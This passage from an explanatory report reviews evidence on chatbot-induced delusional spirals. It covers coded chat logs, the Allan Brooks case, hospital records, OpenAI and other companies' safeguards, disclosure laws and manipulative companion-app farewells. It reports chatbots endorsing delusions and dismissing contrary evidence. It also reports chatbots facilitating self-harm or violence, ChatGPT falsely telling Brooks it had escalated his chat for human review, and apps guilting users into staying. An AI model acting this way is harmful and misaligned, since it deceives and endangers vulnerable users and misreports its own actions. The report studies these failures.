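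Mehl, Werner and Lincoln (2015) pooled trials of this therapy and found that, on average, it reduced delusions modestly more than usual treatment did (d of about 0.27). Its advantage over other psychological treatments was smaller (d = 0.16) and not statistically significant.

A newer version, the Feeling Safe programme, did better. Freeman and colleagues (2021) gave 130 patients with persistent persecutory delusions six months of either Feeling Safe or befriending, in which a therapist offers friendly conversation. Conviction fell about 11 points more on a 100-point scale with Feeling Safe (interval roughly 2 to 20). The reported effect size, d = 0.86, looks large partly because all the patients began highly convinced, so their starting scores varied little. Feeling Safe also addresses sleep, worry and self-confidence, and helps patients test their fears by going into situations they have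 been avoiding.

These trials show that even clinical delusions can weaken, but they did not compare questioning with blunt contradiction, so they don't show whether contradiction entrenches a belief. They also involved months of work by trained therapists, so one good question from a chatbot can't be expected to have the same effect.

A chatbot may have an advantage over a sceptical relative because the user already trusts it. Costello and colleagues found that trust in AI was among the strongest predictors of how easily people changed their minds. People who trusted AI more were easier to talk both into and out of a conspiracy theory.

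## What chat logs and case reports show

The chat logs, interviews and medical records in this section come from people who were in delusional spirals, unlike almost all participants in the experiments described so far. Without a control group, these sources can't measure how much a warning helps, but they show which messages people received, how late some of those messages came, and what people think ended their spirals.

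### Coding 391,562 messages

Moore and colleagues obtained 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Mehta and colleagues used the same people's chats for their statistical model. Moore's team defined 28 codes for behaviours by the user or chatbot, such as endorsing a delusion, claiming to be sentient or discouraging self-harm. A language model then scored each message from 0 to 10 on how clearly it fitted a code.

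To check the model's labels, the researchers rated 560 messages, 20 for each code, without seeing the model's answers. Three people rated each message. The model missed only 8 of the 191 messages that most raters thought fitted a code. But most raters thought 116 of the 299 messages it flagged did not fit, so its counts are more likely to be too high than too low. All three raters agreed on only 74% of messages.

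By this coding, 15.5% of the average participant's messages showed delusional thinking, and more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. All 19 participants treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and 15 expressed romantic interest in it.

After a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average, even after allowing for how far into the conversation the message came. Claims of sentience by the chatbot also predicted longer conversations. Attachment may keep people talking, or people who talk longer may be more attached. Either way, these messages could help a company decide when to suggest a break, although someone in love with a chatbot may be the least willing to take one. These users' longest conversation had 5,067 messages, but half of their conversations had 14 or fewer, so a reminder tied to the length of a single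 chat would often miss these users.

The chatbots also dismissed evidence against the user's beliefs. The model labelled 6,145 messages this way, about 3% of everything the chatbots wrote, with at least five each in the logs of 16 of the 19 people. This count is uncertain because the 560 messages checked included no confirmed example. In one case, a user who thought AI was sentient brought the chatbot articles and accounts from acquaintances that suggested otherwise. The chatbot dismissed them and persuaded the user that their discovery had put them in danger. In Chandra and colleagues' model, a break helps only if the user encounters outside evidence, but this user found some and took it back to the chatbot.

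### What the chatbots did in a crisis

Moore and colleagues read every message the model had labelled suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. The table shows how often the chatbot gave each type of response.

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal messages | After violent messages |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged harm (for suicidal messages, or pointed to outside help) | 56.4% | 16.7% |
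| Encouraged or facilitated harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

The last figure for violence is 17% in the paper's main text but 33.3% in its chart caption and in the researchers' online summary. The 17% may be a mistake, since it nearly matches the rate at which chatbots discouraged violence.

The violence column is also uncertain because the researchers checked the users' messages by hand but relied on the model to label the replies. In the earlier check, raters upheld seven of ten labels for discouraging self-harm, but only three of ten each for discouraging and facilitating violence. The rates also depend heavily on a few people, because only three participants sent five or more suicidal messages and only two sent five or more violent ones.

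Many participants went through repeated crises while using the chatbot. Moore and colleagues infer from this that giving people a crisis-line number may not be effective, and suggest that trained responders could review flagged chats and join the conversation. That may be a good idea, but the logs are weak evidence against crisis-line numbers because they leave out people whom the numbers may have helped.

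Chat logs from people who volunteer for a study of chatbot harm can show that a warning was not enough for some people, but not how many others it stopped. Suppose 1,000 people's harmful beliefs start to escalate and all of them see a warning. Whether the warning stops 900 of them or none, the volunteers come from those who carried on, so a sample of 19 volunteers would look much the same in either case.

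### Allan Brooks

The best-documented delusional spiral is that of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto. In May 2025 he asked ChatGPT to explain pi, and over the next 21 days he spent about 300 hours talking to it. He came to believe that he and ChatGPT had invented a kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. The New York Times obtained the full transcript and published an investigation, which DT Next reprinted as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*.

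Fine print at the bottom of every chat told Brooks that "ChatGPT can make mistakes". He also questioned his belief without prompting. Eight hours in, he asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT told him he was "not even remotely crazy". He asked for a reality check more than 50 times in all, and ChatGPT reassured him each time. This is a problem for any reality-check prompt that only tells users to question their beliefs, because the obvious place to ask is the chatbot.

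Contact with the outside world did not help at first either. At ChatGPT's urging, Brooks wrote to security experts and government agencies, and only one person replied. ChatGPT told him that the others were silent because his findings were so serious, and that a security agency was probably watching him. His best friend, Louis, found the story exciting and got caught up in it too. A referral nudge to talk to a trusted friend may not help if the friend isn't sceptical.

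As the silence went on, Brooks wanted someone qualified to assess the discovery. He asked ChatGPT again whether it had all been a hallucination, and it replied, "The work is sound." He then described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which he used at work. Gemini rated the chance that it was true as "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Brooks confronted ChatGPT with this, and after a long exchange it said that the discovery was not real.

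The fact that Gemini was starting a new chat seems to have mattered more than which company made it. When the reporters gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 excerpts from the conversation, each with fewer than 20 messages, and had them write the next reply, both went along with the delusion. This supports the case for starting a new chat, but the test was small and informal, it used 2025 models, and newer chatbots vary widely on the benchmark that Moore and colleagues built from similar transcripts.

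Brooks was also ready to accept Gemini's answer by then. In Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), he says he had begun to lose his certainty when nobody responded to his warnings. He had access to Gemini all along, but nobody knows whether it would have convinced him in the first week.

### Flags and false promises

OpenAI and MIT had developed classifiers that label messages automatically and could have detected the problem. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler (2025) used them to analyse Brooks's transcript. Futurism reported that they flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming that the user was unique.

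However, Adler ran the classifiers months later on a sample of 200 messages, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. The flags therefore don't show that OpenAI knew about Brooks at the time. They do suggest that a company could detect a spiral like his, if the same classifiers flag far fewer messages in ordinary conversations. An alert on every flagged message would have appeared almost constantly, so a better trigger might be a high rate of flags over a long stretch of conversation.

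After Brooks stopped believing the delusion, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know what had happened. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally", and later that it had marked the conversation for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can do neither. Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team, and the first personal reply he received explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him.

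None of this prolonged the spiral, which was already over. But someone in danger who believes that staff are reviewing the conversation has less reason to call anyone. The one genuine referral also came too late to interrupt the spiral. ChatGPT suggested a mental health professional and a suicide hotline only after Brooks had stopped believing and told it how much harm it had done.

### Doubt without escape

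Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant, had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice before he began discussing with it the theory that reality is a simulation, according to The Star's *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025). ChatGPT told him, "This world wasn't built for you" (quoted in Longreads, 2025). Chandra and colleagues cite Torres, like Brooks, as an example of a user who suspected sycophancy but kept spiraling.

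Someone may suspect that a chatbot is flattering them but still think the praise is deserved. To doubt the belief itself, they need a way to check it, and both men were relying on the chatbot for that.

Users may also want the belief to be true. ChatGPT told Micky Small, a writer interviewed by CBS News, that she had lived thousands of past lives and would soon meet her soulmate. She had moments of scepticism, so a behaviour warning would have repeated something she already half suspected. But the story offered her all she had hoped for, "so I wanted to believe it."

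### What people say ended it

For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through one. Several had come to see the chatbot as alive, and some had acted on their beliefs, for instance by contacting outsiders or pursuing patents. The study's poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, lists rejecting concerns from family and others as part of the experience. One participant had tried to get the chatbot to help analyse the spiral.

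In press interviews about how their harmful beliefs ended, several people describe recognising themselves in somebody else's story. James, who lives in upstate New York, had spent $900 on a computer setup to free ChatGPT from OpenAI when he read an article about Brooks. He told Michigan Public that a few paragraphs in he thought, "Oh my God, this is what happened to me".

Chad Nicholls, a software engineer, believed that he and ChatGPT were teaching other AI models to feel empathy. He had been talking with ChatGPT almost constantly for months when he saw Brooks on television, he says in Dupré's *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions*. Nicholls wondered "what are the odds?" because ChatGPT had made very similar claims to both men.

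Such stories may work because they lead people to question whether what the chatbot told them was meant only for them. If Nicholls really had been uniquely qualified for his mission, ChatGPT would probably not have told a stranger much the same thing. A general warning that chatbots flatter people does not show users that others have been told similar things, but a warning that quoted typical flattering claims might. No one has tested such a warning on people whose harmful beliefs are escalating.

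But stories do not work on everyone. Brooks told Dupré that he gets as many emails from people still in a spiral who insist that his discovery was real as from people like Nicholls. He and Etienne Brisson, founder of the Human Line Project, the organisation behind their support group, say they have the most success with people who have already begun to doubt. Moderators find spiritual beliefs harder to dislodge than beliefs about science or mathematics, because the latter can sometimes be proved wrong.

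Events in the physical world can also interrupt harmful beliefs. The National's *AI users are reporting spirals into paranoia, delusion and psychosis* (2025) describes a man it calls Mr Thomas, who began to pull away from his chatbot on a night when he was stranded and sleeping rough. A relative later helped him get home. An intervention ought to work before a user is harmed this badly.

There is little evidence that losing access to the chatbot is enough to interrupt a delusion. Dupré reports that some members of the support group went back to their delusions and returned within days. Brooks describes people who no longer need ChatGPT because "They see their delusion in everything."

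*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages, going back three months, in which a chatbot suggested she had supernatural powers. But she also had a fever, total insomnia and hallucinations, so it is unclear from her case what effect losing the phone had.

All these accounts depend on people correctly identifying what changed their minds. Someone looking back is likely to credit the last or most dramatic event, such as Gemini's verdict, and overlook the weeks of small disappointments that made it believable. Members of a support group also hear each other's stories repeatedly, which could change how they remember their own. Agreement between studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because they often draw on the same people. The Human Line Project helped Moore and colleagues find participants, and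 James and Brooks both moderate its support group. Brooks's claim that "the cure is human connection" draws on his own experience, but he also represents a group that exists to provide that connection.

The Human Line Project also collected the 185 reports in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*. Only eight mentioned recovery, all written by the affected people themselves. The form for relatives and friends did not ask about recovery, so these reports cannot give a recovery rate. The reports mentioned a chatbot challenging the person's beliefs in only three cases and validating them in 59. But people reporting harm had little reason to mention the times a chatbot disagreed.

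In the same series, clinicians found signs that the person had lost insight, meaning the ability to recognise that something was wrong, in 60% of reports from relatives and friends but only 22% of first-hand reports. Relatives and friends may report more severe cases, or people may not recognise how much their own judgement had declined.

### Clinical records

Medical records do not depend on people volunteering their stories. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for mentions of AI. They found 28 people with a psychotic disorder whose chatbot use had made their psychosis worse. They cite only one earlier analysis, in which Olsen and colleagues identified 38 psychiatric patients in Denmark with potentially harmful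 consequences of chatbot use, a broader category.

Of the 28 Vanderbilt patients, 17 (61%, interval roughly 42% to 76%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 patients who had used chatbots for neutral purposes such as finding recipes. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. The difference could also arise because clinicians ask more questions, including about chatbots, when someone first becomes psychotic.

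People who have a first psychotic episode may already have had other psychiatric problems. Of the 28 patients, 25 had previously taken psychiatric medication and 24 had received outpatient treatment. The researchers judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 18 cases and had triggered new ones in a previously healthy person in only three. Many of these patients therefore had access to a clinician who could have asked about chatbots. Bergson and colleagues recommend that clinicians ask routinely.

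The 28 cases are probably an undercount, because the search could find only what clinicians wrote down. The search also left out anyone without a diagnosis of psychosis, which may exclude people like Brooks. A psychiatrist who read his chats for the New York Times saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, but his own therapist did not consider him psychotic. Messages in a chat may be most likely to help people whose beliefs have not developed into an illness, and few of those people appear in hospital records.

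Delusions can return after successful treatment. Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, treated a 26-year-old woman who had developed delusions while using a chatbot. The delusions resolved after a hospital stay and antipsychotic medication. Three months later, after she had stopped the antipsychotics, restarted prescription stimulants and continued to use chatbots heavily, her psychosis returned and she went back to hospital. Because her medications had also changed, nobody can tell how much chatbot use contributed to the relapse.

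A chatbot can also undermine treatment. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradicted medical advice. A referral might get someone like him to a doctor, but the chatbot could still contradict the doctor's advice the next time he used it.

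## What companies have deployed and what laws require

Allan Brooks's spiral ended before most of ChatGPT's current safeguards existed. OpenAI introduced its break reminder in August 2025, about two months later. It has since changed how ChatGPT handles sensitive chats, let adults name someone to alert in a crisis, and launched a version for teenagers. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have also made some notices compulsory. OpenAI has published figures on how ChatGPT's replies have improved, but the figures don't measure what users believe or do after reading those replies.

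### Breaks, routing and trusted contacts at OpenAI

When OpenAI launched the break reminder, it promised to keep adjusting the timing so that the reminder felt natural. In its announcements, OpenAI doesn't give the session length that triggers the reminder or report whether people who see it stop chatting. It wrote in the launch post that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. But it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly and treats this as evidence that ChatGPT is useful, so someone who kept returning during a delusional spiral would count as a success.

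OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that when the system detects signs of acute distress, it can pass the conversation to a reasoning model, which spends longer on the context before replying. According to OpenAI's tests, such models follow safety guidelines more consistently. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, later said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the switch is temporary and applies message by message. ChatGPT tells users which model is active if they ask.

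A temporary switch to a reasoning model may not help much in a spiral. If that model receives the same conversation history and the usual model then takes over again, the user might get one sober reply among many enthusiastic ones. In Luthra's simulations, chatbots that had been told to be honest went back to affirming delusions within a few turns. Distress is also an unreliable trigger for the switch, because someone who thinks they have made a great discovery may feel wonderful. OpenAI seems to have recognised this problem, as THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) lists detecting users who feel invincible after going without sleep among the company's planned improvements.

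The most elaborate referral feature is Trusted Contact, which lets an adult user nominate another adult, such as a friend or relative. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The nominated person has a week to accept the invitation.
2. If automated monitoring later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
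3. Trained staff review the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour.
4. If they agree that the risk may be serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in. It contains no chat transcript.

ChatGPT falsely told Brooks that it had sent his conversation for human review. Trusted Contact includes human review, but only for self-harm, so a user who confidently writes to security agencies about an imaginary discovery would not trigger it.

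The feature also depends on people setting it up before a crisis. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that a producer opened a new account and saw no mention of it. When she asked about it by voice, ChatGPT suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. Sign-up numbers would not show how often a contact got in touch or whether that helped.

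### How many users show signs of psychosis or mania

In its October 2025 report on sensitive conversations, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.01% of messages contain such signs. The company wrote detailed guides to what these signs look like, asked outside clinicians to review the guides, and used them to identify relevant conversations.

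The estimate could be too high or too low. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of rare cases. If only 0.02% of users really showed these signs, and the system found all of them but also wrongly flagged 0.05% of everyone else, it would report about 0.07%, and roughly five in seven flagged users would be false alarms. The system may also miss people whose messages look ordinary.

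OpenAI's figure estimates possible emergencies related to psychosis or mania, so it also does not measure the number of delusional spirals. OpenAI's guides include isolated delusions as a less severe signal, so someone with a single escalating belief and no other symptoms may not be counted. The figure would include a person whose psychosis has nothing to do with ChatGPT if it showed in their messages.

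OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 but gave no new estimate of psychosis or mania among them. OpenAI had already warned that its methods would change and that later figures might not be comparable.

### Better replies

The October 2025 report also compared an updated GPT-5 with earlier models on conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems. The report called a reply "undesired" if it did not fully follow OpenAI's own guidelines.

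| How OpenAI measured replies | Earlier model | Fall in undesired replies |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from recent real conversations | GPT-5, August 2025 | 65% |
| Clinicians' ratings of difficult conversations | GPT-4o | 39% |
| Automated scoring of more than 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5, August 2025 | 89% (from 73% of replies to 8%) |

The three results are hard to compare because the conversations, graders and earlier models differ. Clinicians who rated the same reply agreed only 71–77% of the time. But the replies probably did improve, since Moore and colleagues also found in an independent test that a later model, GPT-5.4, rarely endorsed delusions.

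More recent figures cover other risks. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's rate of safe responses in difficult long conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and 16% for harm to others. It did not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

None of these figures measures what happened to the user. Someone who reads a careful reply might begin to doubt their belief, but they might also argue until the chatbot gives in, or take the belief to another chatbot. OpenAI could make its reporting more informative by including how often people whose conversations it flags come back and state the same belief.

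### ChatGPT for teenagers

OpenAI has added further safeguards for teenagers. In July 2026, *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) announced more frequent break reminders for them during long sessions. Parents who link their accounts can set quiet hours and receive alerts in some high-risk situations. A month later, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) combined these features with cues that identify ChatGPT as AI. It also said that ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Neither announcement reports whether teenagers take more breaks or become less dependent on the chatbot.

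Common Sense Media, an American advocacy group for children, tested the teen version of ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts, some sent before the August launch and some after. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from the group's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, rated the product an "unacceptable risk". After the launch, ChatGPT failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers thought necessary. On more than a dozen newly linked accounts, the testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating without setting off a parental alert. They received alerts only on accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations.

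OpenAI disputes the results. It told Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, that much of the alert testing took place before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. It also said that its own larger-scale data showed an increase in crisis-line messages displayed to users under 18. However, an increase could mean that detection improved or that more teenagers were in distress, and it doesn't show whether anyone called. The testers were also only posing as teenagers, so their results show how the product behaves, not what happens to young people who use it.

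### Other companies

Anthropic adds a reminder to long chats with its chatbot, Claude, that is addressed to Claude rather than the user. Versions that users published in 2025 included instructions to watch for signs of mania, psychosis or loss of touch with reality, and to raise concerns openly. The reminder might counteract the tendency of safeguards to weaken over long conversations. In December 2025, Anthropic described a banner that offers crisis resources when a classifier detects a risk of suicide or self-harm. It also reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of difficult extended conversations about those subjects, up from 56% for an earlier model, though these figures measure Claude's replies and not their effect on users.

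In November 2025, Character.AI, where users talk to fictional characters, stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations, after first limiting them to two hours a day. It already showed a disclaimer in every chat and a notification after an hour. Meta announced in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version with parental controls. When Google opened its Gemini chatbot to children under 13 in 2025, it suggested that parents explain to them that Gemini is not human. Replika, a companion app for adults, has a help button that leads to crisis resources.

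Limits on minors don't protect adults, who make up most of the published cases of delusional spirals. They also work only if the company can tell which users are minors. In repeated tests by the Youth AI Safety Institute, accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version of ChatGPT, even when the tester claimed to be 13. OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks to estimate a user's age.

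### What the laws require

New York and California regulate companion chatbots, which they define roughly as systems that keep up a personal relationship with the user. The EU rule covers AI systems that interact directly with people, whatever their purpose. Washington State passed a companion chatbot law in 2026 that has not yet taken effect.

| Law | Applies from | When users must learn that they are talking to AI | Other duties |
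|---|---|---|---|
| New York, companion law | 5 November 2025 | At the start (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours in a continuing interaction | A protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including referral to crisis services |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human; for known minors, always, with a reminder at least every three hours | The reminder to minors must also suggest a break; a protocol for suicidal thoughts |
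| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | By the first interaction, unless it is obvious | None during the conversation for ordinary chatbots |
| Washington State, HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | At the start and at least every three hours; every hour for minors | A protocol for self-harm; limits on manipulating minors into staying |

These laws reflect different ideas about how a notice helps. New York's supporters hope to interrupt growing attachment. California's law also relies on a pause to help a young person step back, and its crisis protocol depends on someone in danger using a referral. Article 50 only requires that people know that they are dealing with an AI. A notice can achieve that without changing anyone's opinion, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found in their experiment.

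None of the duties in the table requires a company to warn users that the chatbot may agree with them when they are wrong. If a law requiring a reminder every three hours had applied to ChatGPT, Brooks would have received about 100 reminders over his 300 hours of use, assuming he talked without long gaps. But he already knew that ChatGPT was an AI, and his mistake was believing its false praise of his mathematics.

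The three-hour interval also misses people who return often for shorter chats, as many of the users in Moore and colleagues' logs did.

From July 2027, California will require companies to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The reports will show how often users receive a referral but not whether they contact anyone, so a company that sends more referrals could appear to be doing better even if nobody acts on them.

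### Whether reminders can do harm

In February 2026, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the sociologist Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that mandatory reminders that a chatbot isn't human may be useless or even harmful. They wrote that people who seek out a companion chatbot generally know what it is and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip, so a reminder could draw their attention to the quality that encourages them to open up.

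Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also worry that reminders could cause distress, because a lonely person who is repeatedly told that their one source of support is not a person may feel lonelier. They therefore want researchers to find out when and how to give reminders before lawmakers require them. A reminder set by a timer appears whether the user is enjoying a cheerful role-play or describing suicidal thoughts.

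There is fairly good evidence that people get attached to chatbots even when they know they aren't talking to a human. In an earlier study of 582 Reddit posts about Replika, Laestadius and other researchers found that some users felt obliged to look after the chatbot's emotional needs. But their later article is an opinion piece and reports no trial in which reminders made people lonelier. Ibrahim and colleagues' short experiment also found no sign of such harm.

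A supporter of the laws could reply that the notices impose almost no burden and may protect people who are confused, particularly children. A study of adults who know they are using a chatbot is weak evidence about how a notice affects a nine-year-old who doesn't know. The supporter could add that, since the harm is as unproven as the benefit, it would be odd to withhold basic information from everyone because some users might find it painful.

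That is a good reason to tell people once, clearly, at the start, but a weaker reason to repeat the message to adults every three hours, because most of the possible benefit comes from the first notice and any of the notices could cause distress. The notice is also particularly weak in delusional spirals, because someone who believes they have awakened a conscious machine can agree that it isn't human and still believe it is conscious.

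### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

A break reminder works only if the user leaves, and some companion apps try to keep users from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined three sets of real conversations and found that 11.5% to 23.2% included a farewell such as "gtg" or "talk to you later". The share rose with the length of the conversation and exceeded half in some of the longest. An app therefore often gets a clear signal that an engaged user is about to leave.

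The researchers then tested six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether the companion's reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
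| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%. The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that leaving would hurt the companion, or hinted at something the user would miss. Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion can let users leave without manipulating them. The figures describe the apps as they were when the researchers tested them, and four exchanges with a simulated user cannot show how a companion treats someone it has talked to for months.

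De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot either wished them well or used one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
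| Hint of something to miss | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Refusal to let the user go | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Plea not to abandon the chatbot | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

All five replies increased both measures. The most effective was "before you go, I want to say one more thing". The paper's headline figure is an increase of up to 14 times in engagement, which is so large because people who got a neutral goodbye sent hardly any further messages. The largest increase in time was 82 seconds.

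Curiosity helped to explain why the hint worked, and anger helped to explain why people sent more messages after all five replies. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which participants had written back after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they answered politely, sometimes reassuring the chatbot. In a further experiment, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to stop using the app, so companies that use the tactic may lose users in the long run.

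For someone whose harmful beliefs are escalating, the content of the extra messages may matter more than the extra minute spent chatting. If a break reminder persuades Martin to say goodnight and the chatbot replies that it has noticed something else about the porch lights, he is likely to ask what it is. The effect on a user like Martin could be much larger than on the participants, who had no such belief and had used the chatbot for only 15 minutes. De Freitas and colleagues did not test break reminders, but a company that adds one should also check how its chatbot responds when the user tries to leave. The teen version of ChatGPT has break reminders, but Maxwell (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens’ Safety Guardrails Fail to Flag Crises or Limit Engagement* that Common Sense Media found it still encouraged young people to keep chatting.

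Washington's law restricts companion chatbots from expressing loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a minor tries to end a conversation. Adults will get the notice every three hours, but not this protection.

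## What misinformation research shows about prebunking and accuracy prompts

Almost all the messages companies have deployed reach users during a conversation, whereas prebunking teaches people about a manipulation technique before they encounter it. Misinformation researchers have tested prebunking on tens of thousands of people, along with fact-checkers' labels and reminders to think about accuracy. These experiments are much larger than those on chatbot warnings, but nearly all of them use headlines or social-media posts that participants did not help write.

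### Inoculation theory

The psychologist William McGuire proposed inoculation theory in 1961, by analogy with vaccination. He argued that people can better resist a strong argument against their belief if they have already met a weak version of it together with a refutation. Giving people only more reasons for what they already believed protected them less.

An inoculation has two parts. The first is a warning that someone may try to change the person's mind. The warning is meant to create what the theory calls threat, the recognition that one's position is vulnerable. *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* (2026) suggests that people need enough threat to start defending themselves, but that more does not necessarily help. The second part is a weakened example of a misleading argument with its refutation, such as a silly advertisement that offers a false choice, followed by an explanation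 of the trick.

McGuire inoculated people against specific arguments. Recent researchers mostly teach people to recognise general misleading techniques, so that nobody has to predict which falsehoods they will encounter. Ibrahim and colleagues' behaviour warnings were only a partial inoculation by this standard, because they gave no example.

### Games and videos

In the online game Bad News, players spread their own fake news and learn six misinformation techniques, including polarisation and conspiratorial reasoning. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) found that people who had just played the game rated misleading posts as much less reliable than a control group did (d = 0.78).

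*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested 90-second videos that each explained one manipulation technique, such as emotionally manipulative language or scapegoating. In five laboratory experiments with 5,416 Americans, participants watched a video or a neutral clip and then rated invented posts, some manipulative and some not. The videos improved recognition of the technique (d = 0.28 to 0.68) more than they improved telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones (d = 0.10 to 0.32) or the quality of what participants said they would share (d = 0.10 to 0.22).

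The researchers then ran two of the videos as YouTube advertisements. Within a day, some viewers saw a headline and had to choose which technique it used. Across 22,632 answers, viewers did better than a matched control group by at most about 4.5 percentage points. The effect was h = 0.09, where h measures the difference between two percentages, just below the 0.10 that the team had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest.

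A later campaign on Instagram appears to have done much better. In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) showed young British adults a 19-second video about emotional manipulation. Afterwards, 59.6% of the video group identified the manipulation in a headline, compared with 38.2% of the control group. A gap of about 22 points remained five months later.

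This result calls for caution. The test was a single question with two possible answers, and the control group did worse than chance. The treatment group's poll was open only to people who had watched at least half the video. The researchers also had to target about 188,000 control users to get 403 answers, but only 45,000 treated users to get the same number, so respondents in the two groups probably differed to begin with.

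### Better judgement or more suspicion

Someone can catch more false headlines just by becoming more suspicious of all headlines. Suppose a reader sees ten true and ten false headlines and calls five of the false ones and two of the true ones fake. After a lesson, the reader calls seven of the false ones and four of the true ones fake, which catches more misinformation but shows no improvement in telling true headlines from false ones. Signal detection theory separates this ability from a general tendency to call headlines fake.

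In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham used it to reanalyse earlier experiments on inoculation games, and found that the games mostly made players more suspicious. *Re-examining the bad news game* (2025) summarises the results for one game, Bad News. The largest sample had about 14,000 players and no control group. Discrimination improved by d = 0.17, while suspicion rose by d = 0.40. In a smaller controlled experiment, only suspicion changed significantly. The paper's own test, which used Indian headlines, found no evidence of better discrimination.

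Proponents of inoculation responded with a larger analysis, *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026), which pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos improved people's ability to tell misinformation from reliable information, and neither made people more suspicious overall.

In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Tom Stafford finds this persuasive but not decisive, because all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If the group's fake items were unrealistically easy to spot, more experiments of the same kind would not fix the problem. Stafford also cites an independent study as contrary evidence. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024) found that people in the United States, Poland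 and Hong Kong could become more doubtful of true information as well as false. But it tested fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation, so it is only indirect evidence about inoculation.

### From spotting a technique to judging the truth

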